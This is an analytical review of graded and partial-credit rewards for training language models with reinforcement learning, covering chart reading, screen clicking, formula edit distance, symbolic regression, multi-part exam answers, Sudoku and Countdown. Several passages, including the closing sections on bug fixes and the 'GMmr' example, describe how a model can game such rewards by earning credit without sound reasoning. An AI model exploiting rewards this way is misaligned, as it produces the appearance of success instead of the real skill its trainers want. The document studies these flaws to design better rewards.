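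Guessing a middle value is sensible when the task is to estimate something. For example, a forecaster who expects 10, 20 or 30 visitors may be most useful by saying 19 or 20. But in mathematics, a compromise between three possible answers is usually wrong.

### Tasks where distance is the goal

Verma compares graded rewards by how easily a model can exploit them. In mathematics, rewarding close values "can reward a wrong process that lands near the number". Verma rates the risk as low when a model has to locate an object in an image, because overlap with the correct region is essentially the goal. Reading values from charts and clicking on a screen are similar, because estimating position more accurately is a real improvement in the skill.

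#### Reading charts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to read charts whose bars and points have no number labels. The reader has to compare a bar's height with the axis, so even a careful reading will be slightly off. The researchers count an answer as correct if it is within 2% of the true value, a margin they based on human estimates. (Even so, humans scored only 78.6% on their benchmark.) With d as the relative error, the training reward for accuracy is

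R = (1 − d/0.02)² if d < 0.02, and 0 otherwise.

| Relative error | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 0.5% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.25 |
| 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 2% or more | 0 |

This curve is steep for small errors and gentler near the limit, although the paper describes it the other way round. An error of half a percent removes 44% of the reward, while going from 1.5% to 2% removes only another 6%. Errors outside the margin, whether 5% or 50%, all earn 0. The reward therefore helps a model that can already read the chart roughly become more precise, but it doesn't help when every reading in a group is far off.

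Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training raised accuracy from 50.2% to 60.1% for the smaller model and from 61.9% to 66.0% for the larger one, but the paper doesn't compare this reward with a binary one that uses the same 2% margin. Before any of this training, the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 66.3% when it answered directly. Much of its gain may therefore have come from recovering accuracy it lost by writing out its reasoning.

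Distance can mislead in this task too. If a model reads the wrong bar and that bar is close in height to the right one, it gets the same reward as for a slightly imprecise reading of the right bar.

#### Clicking on a screen

Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, compared several rewards for models that receive a screenshot and an instruction and must click on the right button or icon. A click counts as correct in testing if it lands inside the target. They tried three kinds of reward:

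- a continuous reward of 1 minus the distance to the target, as a share of the largest possible distance;
- a binary reward of +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss;
- a stepped reward with six values from −1 to +1, which gives −0.1 for a miss close to the target, larger penalties for worse misses, and more for hits near the centre than for hits near the edge.

They report that the continuous reward gave a weak training signal and was less stable than the binary one, but they give no scores for it. The signal may have been weak because near misses earned almost as much as hits. If one click hits the target and seven others miss by 2% of the largest distance, the hit earns 1 and the misses earn 0.98. The team used RLOO, which doesn't enlarge small reward differences as GRPO does, so the hit gets an advantage of only 0.02, compared with 2 under the binary reward.

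For the stepped reward, they varied the number of levels in tests with a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Levels in the reward | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 2 (binary) | 65.1% |
| 4 | 65.2% |
| 6 | 65.2% |
| 8 | 64.8% |

Feizi and colleagues chose a six-level reward, but the table gives almost no reason to prefer it to a binary one. The models had already trained on 700,000 examples, and reinforcement learning then added only 2.0 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.3 at 7 billion, which left little room for one reward to outperform another. A weaker model that rarely hit the target might benefit more from partial credit.

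The team designed the stepped reward because half of the models' errors on training examples were near misses, which they define as errors of less than 10% of the largest possible distance. This definition is generous. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, the farthest point from a target in the centre is about 1,100 pixels away, so a miss of less than about 110 pixels counts as near. If the average element in their dataset were square, it would be about 52 pixels wide on such a screen. A near miss could therefore land two buttons away, which may mean that the model misunderstood the instruction.

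#### Dates and counts

For dates and counts, the usefulness of numeric distance as a reward depends on whether the question asks for an estimate. If a model has to estimate when a photograph was taken from the clothes and cars in it, an answer five years off is better than one fifty years off. The reward should then be based on the gap in years. A score based on relative error works poorly here, because it gives 1812 a 0.95 when the correct year is 1912.

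When an agent has to look up a date, the size of its error is weak evidence of how well it searched. In the earlier question about the last king from Britain's House of Hanover, the correct answer was the date William IV died in 1837. An agent that found the right king but gave his date of birth would be off by almost 72 years, while one that chose his brother George IV, who died in 1830, would be off by only seven.

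With counts, too, a closer answer reflects better reasoning in some problems but doesn't necessarily in others. If a photograph shows 47 people and the model answers 45, it probably overlooked two of them, and 46 would be a better count. But if the model is asked how many primes are below 40, an answer that is off by one can come from a method that doesn't find primes at all.

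## Partial matches for formulas, multi-part answers and puzzles

A numeric answer can be scored by its distance from the correct number, but many answers have several parts. A physics problem may ask for a formula, an exam question for four separate results, and a puzzle for a completed grid. For these, a scorer can count the correct parts. How well that count reflects the model's reasoning depends on how the model could have got each part right.

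### Comparing two formulas

The simplest method treats a formula as text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) defines a training reward from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. If D is that distance and n is the length of the longer string, the reward is 1 − D/n.

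This works badly for formulas, because a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one written differently. Suppose the correct answer is "3GMm/r^2", the gravitational force on a spacecraft made of three modules of mass m at distance r from the centre of a planet of mass M. The answer "3mMG/r^2" is the same formula with its factors in another order, but it needs two substitutions to match and scores 0.75. The wrong answer "2GMm/r^2" needs only one and scores 0.88.

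Expression edit distance (EED) compares the structure of the formulas instead. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *PHYBench*, along with a benchmark of 500 physics problems whose answers are formulas.

1. A program converts the model's final formula and the reference into symbolic form and simplifies both.
2. If the two are equivalent, the answer scores 100.
3. Otherwise, the program turns each formula into a tree. Every number, variable, function and operation is a node, and the inputs of an operation hang below it.
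4. The program finds the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other.
5. It divides this number by the number of nodes in the reference tree, which gives a relative distance d.
6. The score is 60 − 100d if d is below 0.6, and 0 otherwise.

The algebra software treats division by r² as multiplication by r to the power −2. The tree for 3GMm/r² therefore has eight nodes. The multiplication node has 3, G, M, m and a power node below it, and the power node has r and −2 below it.

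| Answer | Mistake | Nodes changed | d | EED score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3mMG/r² | none | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2GMm/r² | counted two modules instead of three | 1 | 0.125 | 47.5 |
| 3GMm/r | used the formula for potential energy instead of force | 1 | 0.125 | 47.5 |

EED scores the reordered formula as correct, but it gives a counting slip the same score as the wrong physical law. If the other three rollouts in a group of five scored 0, GRPO would give each mistake an advantage of +1.22. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all nodes equally and doesn't check units. A unit check would reject 3GMm/r, which is an energy. It would not catch every wrong law, since mg sin θ and mg cos θ also differ by one node and are both forces.

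Simplification can also turn a small mistake into a large distance. The expression (a² − b²)/(a − b) simplifies to a + b, whose tree has three nodes. If a model writes 2b² instead of b², nothing cancels, so the tree has 17 nodes and the answer scores 0.

EED gives more credit for getting whole terms right by reducing the penalty for inserting or removing a whole branch. For example, an electric potential may be the sum of contributions from an external field, a charge and a dipole, and a model that omits the dipole term has made one mistake, however many symbols are missing. For a branch of x nodes, the penalty is the smaller of x and 5 + 0.6(x − 5). If a model omits a ten-node term from a 30-node reference, the penalty falls from 10 to 8 and the score rises from 26.7 to 33.3.

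### A score built for evaluation

Qiu and colleagues designed EED to evaluate models, not to train them. They estimate that 500 problems scored with EED distinguish models about as well as 1,500 scored as right or wrong. Their results also provide some evidence that the closeness of a model's formula to the correct one reflects the model's skill. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the average EED score of the wrong answers.

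| Solver | Accuracy | Average EED score | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics students | 61.9% | 70.4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 49.4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.9% | 37.8 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.5% | 24.2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 6.9% | 15.4 | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.6% | 4.5 | 3 |

In this selection, the better solvers' wrong formulas were also closer to the reference. Part of the pattern may come from formatting, because a formula that the program can't read scores 0. The comparison is also between solvers over 500 problems, where accidental matches largely average out, rather than between attempts at one question.

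Another of their analyses, which located the first mistake in seven models' solutions to 50 problems, is less encouraging for partial credit. Between 79% and 96% of these mistakes came after the model had understood the physical situation. Of those later mistakes, 87% to 99% involved introducing a wrong equation, such as assuming that angular momentum is conserved when a magnetic field exerts a torque. The other 1% to 13% were errors in manipulating equations the model already had. Partial credit is easiest to defend for algebra slips, but the first mistake was rarely of this kind. Most of these models were much larger than those in typical training experiments.

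In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended EED to other kinds of answer, creating a score called SEED for a benchmark of 520 problems in condensed matter physics. SEED moves all the terms of an equation to one side before comparing it. It scores the components of a tuple by position and averages the results, and it accounts for whether an interval includes its endpoints. For numbers, it converts units and allows for rounding. SEED scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with expert ratings, higher than for EED or a GPT-4o judge. But the ratings covered a varied set of responses, and a score can correlate well with such ratings by separating good answers from hopeless ones. The correlation doesn't show how well SEED ranks several wrong answers to the same question, which GRPO would need.

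### Rewarding structure and fit

Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, do train a model on partial matches between formulas. Their task is symbolic regression, in which the model receives a table of measurements and has to find a formula that produces them. The prompt also gives the physical meaning and units of each variable. Their reward is

R = R_parse × R_dim × (w₁R_sim + w₂R_equ + w₃R_num),

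where the w's are weights. The first two terms act as a gate. R_parse is 1 if the software can read the formula, R_dim is 1 if its units are consistent, and if either is 0 the whole reward is 0. The other three terms give credit for different kinds of match:

- R_sim compares the two formulas after replacing all numbers except exponents with a placeholder. It combines six features: the operators, the functions, the variables, the number of constants, the order of the symbols and the overall complexity.
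- R_equ is 1 if the two formulas are identical after this replacement, and 0 otherwise.
- R_num is R², the share of the variation in the data that the formula explains, with negative values set to 0.

This reward would score the two spacecraft mistakes differently. The formula with the wrong law has the wrong units and earns 0, while the one with the wrong coefficient earns full marks for R_sim and R_equ. Ignoring coefficients is reasonable here because standard software can fit them to the data once the form of the equation is right.

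The structure term can still reward an accidental match. The formulas x₀x₁ + x₂ and x₀ + x₁x₂ have the same operations, variables and complexity, and differ only in the order of their symbols. If x₁ has no units, both can pass the gate. Numerical fit would usually distinguish them, and fit is close to the real goal in this task, as distance is in chart reading. But a wrong formula can fit well over a narrow range. For x spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the formula x explains more than 99% of the variation in sin x.

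Yao and colleagues trained a model on examples, then applied GRPO with eight rollouts per question. Accuracy is the share of formulas whose largest relative error on the test points is within a set tolerance.

| Model | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 0.018 | 1.2% |
| After training on examples | 0.758 | 43.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.763 | 46.5% |
| With repeated refinement at test time | 0.906 | 55.1% |

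Training on examples accounts for most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added 2.7 points. The last three accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, so the test probably had 256 equations. The gain would then be seven equations, which could be chance. The comparison also introduces all five reward terms at once, so it can't show whether credit for partial structure helped or whether R_equ alone would have worked as well. Removing the physical descriptions from the prompt lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, or two equations, but this tested the input and not the reward.

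### Questions with separate parts

The case for partial credit is stronger when a question has several parts that a model can solve separately. Suppose a question has four parts and the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. Only 6% of its answers will be fully correct, so a group of eight answers has a 60% chance of containing no fully correct one. If the reward is instead the share of parts answered correctly, the chance that all eight answers score the same is below 0.1%.

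This kind of partial credit also doesn't change the best answer. An unsure model maximises the expected share of correct parts by giving the most likely answer to each one. If the parts are independent, this also maximises its chance of getting everything right.

*StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance, describes this reward for exam questions with text and images. A verifier model scores each final sub-answer 1 or 0 against its reference, and the reward is the average score. The verifier's scores matched those of human experts on 96.83% of a test set. The paper has two formulas for the average, which can give different results when a sub-question has several blanks. For example, if a model gets the only blank right in one sub-question and one of three blanks right in another, averaging within each sub-question first gives 0.67, while averaging over all four blanks gives 0.50.

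The model has 200 billion parameters, far more than most in this literature. It scored 79.23 on a science benchmark with the full method and 76.66 without the verifier. Removing the verifier lowered scores by an average of 2.1 points on free-form questions and 0.5 on multiple-choice ones. The smaller drop on multiple choice is plausible because a simple rule already graded those questions. But the paper doesn't specify what reward replaced the verifier, so the gain could come from recognising correct answers in different words rather than from partial credit.

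Exam questions often have parts that build on one another. In one example from the paper, the model first derives the electric potential of a charged ring, then an approximation, then the force on a particle, and finally its oscillation. A mistake in the potential can make all four answers wrong. The model would then get no credit for applying the right method in the later parts, because the verifier ignores the working. The reward is therefore too strict, but it seldom gives credit for anything the model didn't work out.

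### Puzzles whose parts constrain each other

*d1* (2025) trains a model on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where each row, column and two-by-two block must contain the digits 1 to 4. The reward is the share of initially empty cells that the model fills correctly. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) uses the same reward and explains that leaving out the pre-filled cells prevents a model from earning credit by copying the puzzle.

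A correct cell can come from a valid deduction, but a random digit is also right a quarter of the time. With ten empty cells, filling them at random gets 2.5 right on average, and an attempt that gets four right by luck could earn a positive advantage.

The constraints create a second problem. Suppose a row already contains the 4, and the model assigns a 40% probability that the other cells should be 1, 2, 3 and a 30% probability each to 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2.

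| Digits given | Chance that all are correct | Expected share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30% | 0.53 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0% | 0.57 |

The answer 1, 1, 3 has the highest expected reward because each digit is the most likely one for its cell, but it repeats a digit, so it can't be the solution. If grids that break the rules got 0, the answer with the highest expected reward would be 2, 1, 3, which is still less likely to be correct than 1, 2, 3. With an all-or-nothing reward, the most likely complete solution has the highest expected reward.

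Models can nevertheless learn Sudoku from this reward, though how well they learn it depends heavily on the algorithm. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Its Sudoku score was 6.7% before reinforcement learning, 12.9% with the algorithm from *d1* and 93.0% with their own, which uses the same reward rule. Their method also trains the model to imitate its own rollouts that score at least 0.99, so a complete solution gets reinforcement that a partial one doesn't. These results don't include a comparison with an all-or-nothing reward.

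In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It earns 1 for reaching the target with exactly those numbers, 0.1 for using the right numbers but missing the target, and 0 otherwise. This reward also gives partial credit, but the 0.1 doesn't depend on how close the result is to the target. The table shows three attempts to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25.

| Expression | Result | Follows the rules? | Reward |
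|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 3 × 7 | 46 | yes | 1 |
| 25 × 7 − 3 | 172 | yes | 0.1 |
| 25 + 25 − 7 + 3 | 46 | no, uses 25 twice | 0 |

The second expression misses the target by 126 but still earns more than the third, which reaches it. The 0.1 is a reward for obeying the rules, and *Back on Track* (2026) says it is meant to encourage the model to use the correct numbers. Under GRPO, this reward works like the format floor for search agents, so it helps only while some rollouts still break the rules.

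### Whether a correct step had to earn each match

Partial credit for separate exam results works better than credit for shared symbols because a model usually has to solve a part to get it right, while the symbols in a formula often appear in the question. In the spacecraft problem, a model could multiply all the letters together and answer GMmr. This answer contains almost no physics, but it scores 22.5 under EED because three deletions turn the reference tree into its tree. That is more than the average wrong answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro scores. Yang's reward for units and fractions had the same weakness.

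Dividing an answer into parts doesn't help if the parts are easy to guess. *StructVRM* also describes splitting multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements, partly to discourage reward hacking. If a question becomes four statements and the reward is the share correct, random guessing earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 for choosing one of four options at random. Requiring all four statements to be right would reduce the average to 0.06.

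Researchers have also trained models to fix software bugs by rewarding textual similarity between the model's code change and the developers' change. A code change often includes unchanged lines around the edit, which a model can copy without identifying the bug. If the real fix replaces "<" with "<=" in a 200-character passage, a model that leaves the passage and its bug unchanged has a character-level similarity of 0.995. A working fix that takes another approach could score far lower. Running tests on the repaired program would avoid both errors, provided the tests cover the bug.

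A more direct solution is to check the steps themselves. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) adds a reward for correct steps when training an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems. A checker runs an average of 7.34 tests on each solution, and the reward depends on how many the solution passes. With a reward for the final answer alone, every solution received the same reward in 29.9% of groups. The checker reduced this to 9.3%. It fully rejected only 4.9% of the correct solutions that ran successfully, but its false positives reached 15.8%. These came from mistakes the checker didn't cover, most often in the final simplification. A solution that fails only there is a useful near miss, because the model had to get the earlier steps right to reach it.
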